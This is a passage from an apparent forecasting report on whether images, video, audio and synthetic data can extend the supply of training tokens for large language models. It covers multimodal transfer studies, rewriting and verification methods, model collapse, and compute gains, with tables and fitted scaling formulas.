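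Epoch AI estimates that there are 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio recordings. With good compression, each second takes less than 1,500 bits, equivalent to fewer than 100 text tokens, so the total is perhaps 50 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

Text, images, video and audio together make about 1,030 trillion tokens. That is twice as many as text alone, and enough for a training run that uses four times as much compute. Epoch AI puts the increase in compute at ten times, which would require three times as many tokens as text alone. It suggests that images and video might each contribute as much as text, but its central estimates give each of them only 220 trillion tokens.

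The estimate depends mostly on how many tokens an image is worth. Chameleon-34B, a multimodal model from Meta, uses 1,024 tokens per image. The table, which leaves out audio, shows the estimate for different values.

| Tokens per image or second of video | Where the figure comes from | Visual tokens | All tokens, relative to text alone | Largest run, relative to text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
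| 22 | Epoch AI, central estimate | 440 trillion | 1.9x | 3.5x |
| 30 | Epoch AI, estimate of the text stock | 600 trillion | 2.2x | 4.7x |
| 100 | Epoch AI, high estimate | 2,000 trillion | 4.9x | 24x |
| 1,024 | Chameleon-34B | 20,500 trillion | 41x | 1,700x |

Every row has the same number of pictures, so a model doesn't have 41 times as much to learn in the last row, but the pictures do take more compute to process. A single pass over 20,500 trillion tokens with the baseline model's 41 trillion parameters would take about 5e30 FLOP, 25 times the baseline run.

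### How the high case reaches 20 quadrillion

Epoch AI illustrates the top of its range with high values for every input:

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 2 quadrillion tokens |
| Add 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each | 6 quadrillion |
| Double the stock by 2030 | 12 quadrillion |
| Remove 80% as low quality | 2.4 quadrillion |
| Train on the rest for ten passes | 24 quadrillion |

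Epoch AI rounds this to about 20 quadrillion. But the last step treats the tenth pass as worth as much as the first, which is too generous, especially for images. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5 billion image or audio tokens up to five times. They fitted the same kind of formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used for text, but R* was only 1.0 for images and 1.76 for audio, compared with about 15 for text. A second pass over images was worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. By this formula, repeating a set of images can never be worth more than seeing twice as many new images once.

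With these values for images and Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for text, ten passes give about 9.4 quadrillion effective tokens instead of 24 quadrillion. The largest run falls from nearly 2e32 FLOP to about 3e31, which is still over 100 times the baseline. But two thirds of the effective tokens are text, so the high case depends mainly on the assumption that there is four times as much text as the median estimate.

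Images may tolerate repetition better than Khandelwal and colleagues found, because their experiments used mixture-of-experts models. They cite evidence that such models also overfit to repeated text faster than dense models do.

### Why these are not effective tokens

Epoch AI's conversion measures how much space a picture takes up after compression. This can differ greatly from how much a model learns from the picture, partly because neighbouring video frames are often nearly identical. An hour-long lecture filmed with a fixed camera counts as about 79,000 visual tokens, even if almost nothing moves.

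Strong compression also discards detail. At 384 bits, an image takes up as much space as 48 letters of plain text, so a compressed photograph of a printed page can't keep the page's 3,000 or so letters. A tokeniser that uses 1,024 tokens can preserve much more, but training takes about 32 times as much compute per image as with 32 tokens. The estimate of 22 tokens per image therefore describes images that take little compute to train on and keep little detail.

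Training on images, even detailed ones, may not improve text prediction at all. To find out how much fresh text images can replace, researchers would need to train models on both and measure the loss on text.

### Early evidence on mixing kinds of data

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, compared models trained on two modalities, or kinds of data, with separate models that had seen the same number of tokens of each. If the joint model did worse, they called this competition, and if it did better, synergy. Their formula has roughly this form:

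joint loss = average of the separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is a constant benefit from combining the two modalities. The last two terms measure competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. The benefit and the competition are equal at the "competition barrier", beyond which joint training is better. Epoch AI cites this work as evidence that speech and text can help each other, perhaps more so at larger scales.

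However, a caption is easier to predict when the model can see the picture, so a model trained on image-caption pairs can have a lower joint loss without getting better at predicting text on its own. Khandelwal and colleagues leave out the constant C for this reason. They argue that with unlimited text and a large enough model, adding images shouldn't change the lowest possible loss on text.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) examined how the loss falls with compute when models learn from text, captioned images and documents that mix the two. The average loss fell as C^(−0.049), where C is training compute, almost the same as the C^(−0.048) reported for GPT-3 on text. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the average loss by about 11%. These exponents apply to the whole loss, so they can't be compared with the exponent of 0.178 in the Chinchilla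 law, which applies only to the reducible loss.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* compares 457 models, some of which processed images and text in one network from the start (early fusion), while others passed images through a separate vision network first (late fusion). Early fusion did better in small models, but the two designs performed similarly in larger ones. The results suggest that multimodal training scales about as reliably as text training, but they don't measure how much text an image can replace.

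### What happened to text prediction

Three studies from 2026 measured the effect on text more directly. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues trained models from scratch with different data mixtures and different amounts of compute. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, by researchers at Meta and Oxford, compared training on 50 billion text tokens alone with training on those tokens plus 50 billion visual tokens of different kinds. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 268 training runs with text, images and audio.

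The first two studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Various sizes, at 1e21 FLOP | Multimodal or text only | Perplexity 13.3 instead of 13.6 |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse | Various sizes, at 1e21 FLOP | Multimodal or text only | Perplexity 12.3 instead of 12.0 |
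| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | 2.3 billion parameters, 1.5 billion active | Natural images added | Perplexity up by 0.075 |
| Same | Same | Video added | Perplexity up by 0.052 |
| Same | Same | Plain coloured backgrounds added | Perplexity down by 0.211 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, sparse | Half the tokens from images (fitted formula) | Like losing 24% of the text and 20% of the parameters |

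Tong and colleagues found small changes in loss, of −0.022 nats for the dense models and +0.025 for the sparse ones. Under the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the decrease is equivalent to adding about 30% more text at this scale, and the increase to losing about a quarter of it. This conversion is rough because the coefficients were fitted to different text.

Even an improvement in text loss is weak evidence of transfer. Training on plain single-colour backgrounds improved text loss more than training on photographs or video did, although the backgrounds contain no knowledge that could help a model predict an article. Pictures of random noise also helped, so the benefit doesn't come from what the pictures show. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests that simple visual tasks let training on images and training on text support each other, while realistic images compete with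 text for the model's capacity.

Tong and colleagues blame captions for much of the harm to text prediction. In a test with 520 billion text tokens and 520 billion multimodal tokens, adding video without captions slightly improved the loss on held-out web text, while adding captioned images did worst of the three mixtures. Captions differ from ordinary web text, and captions rewritten by a model, which differed more, did more harm. But all three mixtures did slightly worse than text alone on a second, less familiar collection of text. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, images used mainly without captions also raised perplexity, so captions can't be the whole explanation.

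Khandelwal and colleagues estimate a larger cost. Their formula for the text side is:

effective text tokens = text tokens × e^(−0.558 × share of images)

When 100 billion image tokens are added to 1 trillion text tokens, images make up 9% of the mixture and the text is worth about 950 billion tokens. In an equal mixture, the text is worth only 76% of its original amount. A separate term reduces the number of parameters effectively available for text. All the images had captions, which may have increased the harm to text.

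The coefficient of −0.558 is uncertain. It ranged from −0.04 to −0.58 when the researchers fitted the formula without their larger models, and removing all the transfer terms hardly changed the average error. Audio had a small positive effect on text (+0.146), but the uncertainty was larger than the effect, so the best estimate is that audio neither helps nor harms.

The timing of multimodal data matters too. When Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a model that had seen only text, using 10 billion text tokens and 40 billion image and audio tokens, its text loss rose sharply and had not stabilised by the end. The loss did stabilise when they used 40 billion text tokens and 10 billion image and audio tokens.

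### What multimodal models gain

Text helps models learn about images much more consistently than images help with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion text tokens. The models improved in all four groups of image question-answering tests and generated better images.

Other kinds of data can be more useful than extra examples of the task. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. Models trained on only 20 billion such tokens, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or ordinary text, did better. A developer who wants a model that understands images can therefore use a varied dataset even when specialised examples are scarce.

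Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped their models understand images but interfered with generating them. This partly conflicts with the other two studies, in which text also improved image generation. The difference may arise because Khandelwal and colleagues' models generated images token by token, while the other studies used diffusion, which gradually removes noise.

A multimodal model can learn some things only from paired data, such as a picture and a recording that belong together. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) trained a small model to find the last digit of the sum of a number shown in a picture and one spoken in a recording. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings never helped with this task, and the model needed about 2,900 different pairs before it improved at all. Unpaired data did help it identify digits from the picture or the recording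 alone. These were classification tests on models with at most 210 million parameters, but they suggest that a trillion uncaptioned images are a poor substitute for a trillion captioned ones. Video is more useful here because its pictures and sound are already paired.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter may not hold for images either. These are the fitted powers by which the best number of parameters and tokens grow with compute:

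| Study | Data | Power for parameters | Power for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | Images and text together, dense | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Tong and colleagues | Text, dense | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues | Images, dense | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | Text, sparse | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues | Images, sparse | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text, sparse | 0.50 | 0.50 |
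| Khandelwal and colleagues | Images, sparse | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio, sparse | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If the optimal number of tokens grows with compute as C^0.63, ten times as many images support a training run with 39 times as much compute, rather than the 100 times implied by C^0.5. Tong and colleagues calculate that, for dense models, the optimal ratio of visual data to text grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such imbalance, but they used different training methods, so the right exponent for frontier models is unknown.

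### Words hidden in speech and video

Transcribed speech is text, so it avoids the problem of transfer. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. At that rate, Epoch AI's estimated stock of public audio would contain at most 1.7 trillion to 3.3 trillion tokens of speech, and its estimated 10 trillion seconds of video would contain at most another 33 trillion.

The estimate of about 37 trillion tokens is an upper limit, since it assumes constant talking and no duplicate recordings. It would add 7% to the text on the indexed web, enough for a training run about 15% larger. The gain could be greater if speech is better than the average web page, since developers discard most web pages. If all 37 trillion tokens were usable, they would increase the 60 trillion to 100 trillion unique tokens of good web text by 37% to 62%. A 62% increase would allow a training run 2.6 times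 as large.

Developers can also extract text from scanned pages and screenshots. If one image in a hundred contained 100 words, the 10 trillion images would provide another 13 trillion tokens before filtering.

For text prediction, transcribing a recording also takes much less compute than training on it directly. The hour-long lecture contains 12,000 tokens of transcribed speech, compared with 79,000 visual tokens and up to 360,000 audio tokens.

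### How large the gain could be

The evidence supports a much smaller gain from images, video and audio for text prediction than for multimodal training. The table compares each source of data with web text alone. The figures for a multimodal model assume that every token is useful for some part of training.

| Goal and source of data | Data, relative to web text | Largest run that the data support |
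|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, from images and video | 0.76x to 1.3x | 0.6x to 1.7x |
| Text prediction, from transcribed speech | Up to 1.07x, or 1.6x if nearly all of it is usable | Up to 1.15x, or 2.6x |
| Multimodal model, from all data | 2x on central figures, 3x according to Epoch AI | 3x to 4x, or 10x |

The range for images and video comes from small experiments, some of which found a positive effect and others a negative one, so a forecaster should assume that they bring no gain for text until there is better evidence. A gain of a few percent from transcribed speech is fairly safe to assume, but a larger one depends on the quality of the transcribed speech.

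Epoch AI estimated that one pass over the text of the indexed web would take a training run of 8e28 FLOP. For multimodal models, adding images, video and audio could increase that three to four times, to between 2.4e29 and 3.2e29 FLOP, just above the baseline of 2e29. Developers could therefore use these kinds of data to keep training runs growing on trend, but about half the tokens, and so about half the compute, would go to data that may not improve text prediction at all.

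## What synthetic data adds

Synthetic text avoids the uncertainty about whether images help a model predict words. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens because the evidence was mixed. Any gain from it would raise the data limit above the baseline. The size of the increase depends on how much a model learns from each generated token and how much compute is needed to generate it.

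### Three ways to make data

Developers can make synthetic data by rewriting existing text, having a model write new text, or collecting many attempts at a problem and keeping those that pass a check. The new information comes from a different source in each case.

In rewriting, a model follows an instruction to change a document, for example into a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the document, and the model adds new wording and structure, and sometimes knowledge of its own. A second version can help because a model trained on only one phrasing of a fact may have learned the phrasing better than the fact.

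When a model writes new text, it starts from little more than a topic or a few keywords. Nearly everything in the result comes from the model's parameters, and so from its training text. The model can combine facts in new ways or work out their consequences, but it can't report an event that was in neither its training data nor its prompt.

Of these methods, only generating and checking regularly adds information from outside the model and its documents. A program runs the code, verifies the proof or applies the rules of a game, and the result may contain information that the model lacked. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, identifying it provides log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits of information, while checking an attempt that was certain to pass provides none.

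### What generation costs

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the generator and the new model are the same size, generating each token once therefore adds a third to the compute needed for training. But a model trained only on the ordinary output of a generator its own size may not get much better than that generator.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of getting past this problem. It imagined a generator with N parameters and a new model trained with ten times as much compute. Under compute-optimal scaling, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. The generator improves its output by reasoning step by step, which takes ten times as much computation per token of finished text. Earlier research had found that this raises the quality of a model's answers about as much as ten times the training compute would. The costs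 per token are then:

generation = 10 × 2N = 20N

training = 6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N

Generating synthetic data takes about as much compute as training on them, so using them doubles the total compute. The baseline budget of 2e29 FLOP would then leave about 1e29 for training.

"Ten times larger" here refers to training compute. A model with ten times the parameters would use 100 times the training compute. If step-by-step reasoning could close that gap too, using 100 times the compute per token, generation would take 3.3 times as much compute as training.

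The calculation assumes that extra reasoning improves training text as much as it improves answers. Reasoning step by step helps a model get a sum right, but it may not make an essay more informative as training text. If matching the quality of ordinary human text took 100 times the computation per token instead of ten, a model with ten times the generator's training compute would need more than 11 times the total compute. Extra reasoning also tends to stop helping after one or two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative and noted that nobody had yet shown the technique working in frontier pretraining.

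Rewriting is far cheaper because a small model can do it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count two operations per parameter for reading the source and two for writing the new version. If M is the number of parameters in the rewriter and s the share of training tokens that are rewritten, the total is:

compute = 6ND + 4M × sD

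Rewriting all 820 trillion tokens of the baseline run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model would take about 5.6e24 FLOP, or 0.003% of the training budget. Using a rewriter as large as the new model would add 67%, and a still larger one could take more compute than the training run itself. The compute needed for synthetic data therefore depends heavily on how good the generator has to be.

### How good the rewriter has to be

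Synthetic data can improve on carefully filtered web text, but the result depends on the prompt used to produce it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for rewriting documents by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten, and averaging each model's scores on 12 tests. DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text, scored 13.8 out of 100, and most of the prompts from earlier research did no better. Turning documents into mathematics problems raised the score to 15.3, and turning them into tables, lists of questions or tutorials also beat DCLM.

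A rewriter with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion. This was still roughly true when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. The best rewriter in that case had 12 billion parameters and was ahead by only 0.2 points.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) measured loss instead of test scores and found that the largest useful rewriter was bigger. Rewriters with 8 billion parameters beat those with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than 8 billion on one style of rewriting and worse on the other. The benefit of a larger rewriter ends at different sizes in the two studies, but both sizes are far below that of a frontier model.

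### How much rewriting helps

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They took text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite some of it as clear, encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on the original pages. But models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

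A speed-up of 5 to 10 times is close to an order of magnitude, but the comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, and rewriting them into clean prose achieves some of what developers already achieve by filtering. The benefit also seemed to shrink in larger models, which tolerated less synthetic text.

Roberts and colleagues used a stronger starting point, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Their scaling law adds one feature to the Chinchilla formula, an irreducible loss that depends on the share of rewritten text:

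L(N, D, s) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(s)

They fitted it to small runs and used it to find the share that gives the lowest loss once the compute used for rewriting is counted. For general text, the best share rose from under 10% at 3e18 FLOP to 32% at 1e22 FLOP, where it levels off. Much of the rise occurs because rewriting a token takes less compute relative to training on it as models grow. Producing a token with the 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter takes 11 times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model on it, but 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it.

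Roberts and colleagues then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at the predicted share, using 33 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. It averaged 0.983 bits per byte across 16 text collections, compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on the original pages. The prediction was off by 1.1%.

That average improvement of 7% came mostly from text unlike the training data. The loss on a collection of programming languages fell by 37%, which accounts for a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from social media and broad web mixtures. On Wikipedia, newspaper text and three collections of general web pages, the change in loss ranged from a fall of 1.4% to a rise of 0.4%. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, while the rewriter had trained on a lot of it, so some of the rewriter's knowledge probably passed to the new model through the rewritten pages.

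Even a 1% reduction in loss is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute at 1e22 FLOP, according to the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, although these were fitted to different text. So rewriting the kind of text the model already has seems to be worth less than a doubling of compute.

### When the text is fixed

Fresh text was plentiful in these experiments. The more relevant case for the end of the decade is a developer who has used all the good text and must choose between repeating it and rewriting it.

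Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested this with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. The best model trained by repeating the text reached a loss of 3.55 nats on held-out web pages. Adding 32 rewritten versions of every document lowered the loss to 3.41, which repetition would reach with 1.48 times as much real text. The gain had nearly levelled off by then. There were about 18 synthetic tokens for each real one, and together those 18 helped about as much as half an extra real token.

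Arranging the same material differently helped more. When Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, the gain rose to 1.64 times. When they split the original into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next, it rose to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains. Their method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to reward the rewriter for versions that are well written, faithful to the source and informative for the model being trained, given its current state. They update the rewriter whenever that model stops improving. They gave most of their models a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text and measured how much fresh text a model would need to get the same test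 scores.

| Parameters | Real text | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro | Gain over repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2x |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6x |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7x |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4x |

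The 2-billion-parameter model even beat one trained on the same number of fresh tokens. This result calls for caution because the nine tests are multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, and SynPro turns much of the text into questions and answers. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, SynPro closed only 42% of the gap between repetition and fresh text. HellaSwag is the test closest to ordinary text prediction, so the improvement in loss is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

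### Whether the rewriter is supplying the knowledge

All these rewriters were trained on far more text than the models that learned from their output. Kim and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on around 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as their own model. If the benefit comes from knowledge that the rewriter learned from other text, it won't be available to a frontier developer whose rewriter has already been trained on all the available text.

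Roberts and colleagues tested this by training each rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens as the final model. Each rewriter was the same size as the final model. It was trained on the text once, then fine-tuned on 7 million tokens that a stronger model had rewritten. Even so, training on mixtures that included its output worked better than repeating the original text at every model size up to 3 billion parameters.

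The best share of rewritten text rose with compute. For the largest model, it was 13% with enough compute for three passes over the text and 71% with enough for 24. Models that only repeated the text began to overfit after about three passes. This is the most encouraging result for frontier training, because it means rewriting can get more out of a fixed collection of text without outside help. But the gain differed between subjects. On general question answering, repeating the text remained slightly better for budgets of up to six passes.

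A model can also outperform its rewriter. The 22-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its rewriter's training compute but had a lower loss on 10 of the 16 collections. However, it was compared with the rewriter's instruction-tuned version, which was probably fairly easy to beat because instruction tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting plain web text.

### Whether the gain survives in large models

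Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, predict that it doesn't. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted a formula in which each paraphrased token counts as a fraction η of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of paraphrased ones. As with the formula for repeated text, the effective tokens that paraphrasing can add have a ceiling, but here the ceiling falls as the model grows. With the fitted values and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing can add at most 18 times the original text for a model with 50 million parameters, 0.7 times for one with 600 million and 0.03 times for one with 7 billion. Above about 190 million parameters, repetition has a higher ceiling than paraphrasing.

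Roberts and colleagues dispute this because their own 22-billion-parameter model clearly benefited. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured loss on the same kind of text that they trained on, where Roberts and colleagues also found little improvement. The larger model improved mainly on subjects that its training text covered badly. The prediction for 7 billion parameters is also an extrapolation by a factor of more than ten, from experiments that used one fixed rewriter.

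### New text from a model

Text written from scratch by a model has a weaker record. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters on topics drawn from Common Crawl, and training on these alone gave a notably higher loss than training on the web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. For small models and datasets, the best share of textbooks was below 5%.

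Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known models trained on this kind of text. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of the later versions argue that such text improves reasoning in large training runs, but acknowledge that it weakens a model's grounding in facts and may make the model produce made-up information more often.

Generated text works better in a narrow subject. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a set of mathematics problems by extracting concepts from web documents and combining them into new questions, which other models then answered. They trained three existing Llama models further on up to 7.4 million of these examples, about 4.5 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model then solved 60% of the problems in MATH, a standard test, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71%.

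The error rate followed a modified scaling law:

error = B/(K + D^β) + E

K represents what the model had learned about mathematics before this training. Qin, Dong and colleagues extrapolate the curve and predict that returns will diminish after about 300 billion tokens, when both models would score roughly 81%. Continuing to 4 trillion tokens would add only 2 to 4 points. The position of the predicted plateau is uncertain because it is at 67 times the largest dataset they tested. The prediction also applies to only one test and one way of making problems.

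### Attempts that a program can check

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a developer can turn compute into data. A model writes many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer runs each one against a set of tests and trains on those that pass. Reinforcement learning uses the test results more directly, making successful attempts more likely and, in many versions, failed ones less likely. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned entirely from games against itself, where the winner could be determined from the rules.

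The compute needed to generate synthetic data depends on the pass rate. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the model writes 1/p tokens for each one the developer keeps. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating it, so generation takes 1/(3p) times as much compute as training on the result. The two are equal at a pass rate of one in three, and generation takes 33 times as much at one in 100. Epoch AI estimates that for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the network. For INTELLECT-2, the ratio was four.

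This kind of data needs problems of the right difficulty. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the check provides no information, so developers have to find harder problems as the model improves. Even a well-chosen problem gives at most one bit of information per attempt on average, although an attempt may be thousands of tokens long. The model gets better at finding solutions but learns few new facts.

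The check also has to be reliable, especially when success is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the tests accept every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted solutions are then wrong. If 10% of attempts are correct instead, only about 8% of the accepted solutions are wrong. Outside mathematics and programming, checks are usually less reliable. Epoch AI suggests that language models could judge research papers or stories, because judging these is also easier than writing them, but it expects the benefit to level off when the judge makes mistakes.

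No study has measured how many fresh text tokens such attempts replace, and the question may not have a useful answer. A million verified proofs might greatly improve a model's mathematics but do little for its predictions of news articles. Such data can keep training compute growing when text runs short, but a forecaster shouldn't add its tokens to D in the Chinchilla formula when predicting loss on ordinary text.

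### What developers use

In 2024 Epoch AI judged that synthetic data reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Developers have since made it a normal part of pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nvidia rewrote two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, and that several recent models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. They also released 486 billion synthetic tokens of their own.

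*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, describes 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, books, reasoning and synthetic data. SK Telecom used stronger open models as well as its own to make new synthetic data. It greatly increased the share of software-engineering data and of records of models using tools, and added instruction-style text in the later stages of pretraining. Meta used synthetic data in Llama 3.1 for long documents, less common languages and tool use, where good human examples are scarce or expensive.

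These uses mostly fill gaps or improve quality. None involves nearly enough text to replace the web. Two trillion tokens are about 0.25% of the 820 trillion in the baseline run.

### Model collapse

The main worry about synthetic data is that models trained on the output of other models will gradually get worse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* how this can happen. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models lost the rarer parts of the original distribution and made errors that the first had not.

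Sampling alone can cause the loss. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A sample of 10,000 words from the model has a 37% chance of not containing the word. If the next model is trained on a sample without the word, it can't learn the word or pass it on to later models. Rare words disappear while common ones remain, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Errors in the models add to the effect.

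Later models in the chain can't recover the word unless the developer has kept the human text. In a reply the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that Shumailov and colleagues had mostly replaced the old data in each round, whereas real developers would add new data to what they had. In a simple regression model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its value after the first round. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping a tenth of the original data left only minor damage.

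Further theoretical work by Dohmatob and colleagues was less reassuring. As Kang and colleagues describe it, a single round of training on synthetic data can raise the loss sharply, and a 1% share of synthetic data can harm a small model trained on children's stories. The concern is that synthetic text has a fixed flaw, so adding more of the same mixture eventually stops helping.

The large experiments with rewritten text have not shown this deterioration. Kang and colleagues found none in the range they tested, and they estimated from fitted curves that every mixture had a lower irreducible loss than web text alone. However, their results with textbook data partly matched the theory, with higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when there was little data.

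The difference makes sense if a source document keeps the rewriter from drifting. Yu and Xiong sorted original documents into eight groups by meaning and checked whether the rewritten versions stayed in the same group. After the rewriter was trained with a reward for faithfulness, 99% did, up from 42% before. The rewritten text was still slightly more predictable than human text, so it had lost some variety.

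All these experiments cover a single round, in which a model learns from the output of one trained mostly on human text. Developers will go through many rounds, partly without choosing to, because the web contains a growing amount of machine-written text. Roberts and colleagues kept only pages from before 2023 to limit how much of it they included. Collapse therefore looks avoidable for a developer who keeps human text in the mixture and ties synthetic text to sources or checks. The risk of collapse is still a good reason not to replace most human text with freely generated text.

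### How many effective tokens this yields

These are the gains that researchers have measured or fitted as a multiple of some amount of text.

| Study | Method | Gain | Compared with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | One third rewritten text | 5x to 10x | Unfiltered web pages | Loss |
| Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis | Unlimited paraphrasing, 600 million parameters | 1.7x | One pass over the text | Loss, fitted formula |
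| Kim and colleagues | 32 rewritten versions per document | 1.48x | Repetition | Loss |
| Kim and colleagues | Versions joined, or explanations inserted | 1.64x to 1.80x | Repetition | Loss |
| Yu and Xiong | SynPro | 3.4x to 8.6x | Repetition | Test scores |

None of these gains reaches tenfold over what developers already get from filtering and repetition. SynPro's gain is 18 to 56 times compared with a single pass over the original text, but repetition alone accounts for a factor of five to eight.

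The baseline run needs 820 trillion tokens, or 2.7 times the usable stock of 300 trillion. That stock already allows for repetition, so a forecaster can multiply it by gains measured against repetition. Gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times would raise it to between 440 trillion and 540 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of 6e28 to 9e28 FLOP. SynPro's lowest gain, 3.4 times, would raise it to 1,020 trillion tokens, which could support a run of 3e29 FLOP. Whether rewriting could supply enough data for the baseline run therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict text or to answer questions about it.

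The baseline budget may be too small for even the smaller gains, because Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited training compute. With 18 synthetic tokens for every real one, 100 trillion tokens of good web text would become 1,900 trillion, more than twice as many as the baseline run could process at 20 tokens per parameter. Their experiment used only 200 million real tokens, and nobody knows whether the same multiple holds with 500,000 times as many.

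The evidence for larger gains is stronger in mathematics and programming, though it isn't expressed in effective tokens. Roberts and colleagues found that the best training mixture for both subjects eventually consisted entirely of rewritten text, which cut the loss on mathematics by 40% and on code by 49% at 1e22 FLOP. Their original pages had little good material on either subject, so a developer with a large collection of code would gain less. But programs can check a model's answers in both subjects, and the supply of problems and the cost of attempts will limit the data long before the supply of human text does.

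## What the gains do to the predicted loss

Some of these developments add training compute, some add tokens, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. The table gives all of these gains in orders of magnitude, where 0.3 is a doubling, 0.5 is about a tripling and 1.0 is a factor of ten.

| Development | Gain (orders of magnitude) | In the baseline? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
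| Largest single site in early 2028, compared with Grok 4's run | 1.3 in compute | Yes, all but 0.1 | A developer who gives the whole site to one run |
| More work per watt, 2024 to 2030 | 0.6 to 0.8 in compute | Yes, 0.6 of it | Enough chips, and money to buy them |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.3 in compute | Yes | Stable training at 8 bits |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic | 0.3 to 0.5 in compute at peak speed, less in practice | No | A smaller loss penalty |
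| Training runs three times as long | 0.5 in compute | Yes, but recent runs are much shorter | Developers willing to wait |
| Training across many sites | 0.3 to 0.8 in compute | Yes | Chips and power at those sites |
| Using older and scattered chips | Up to 0.2 in compute | No | Chips that customers don't need |
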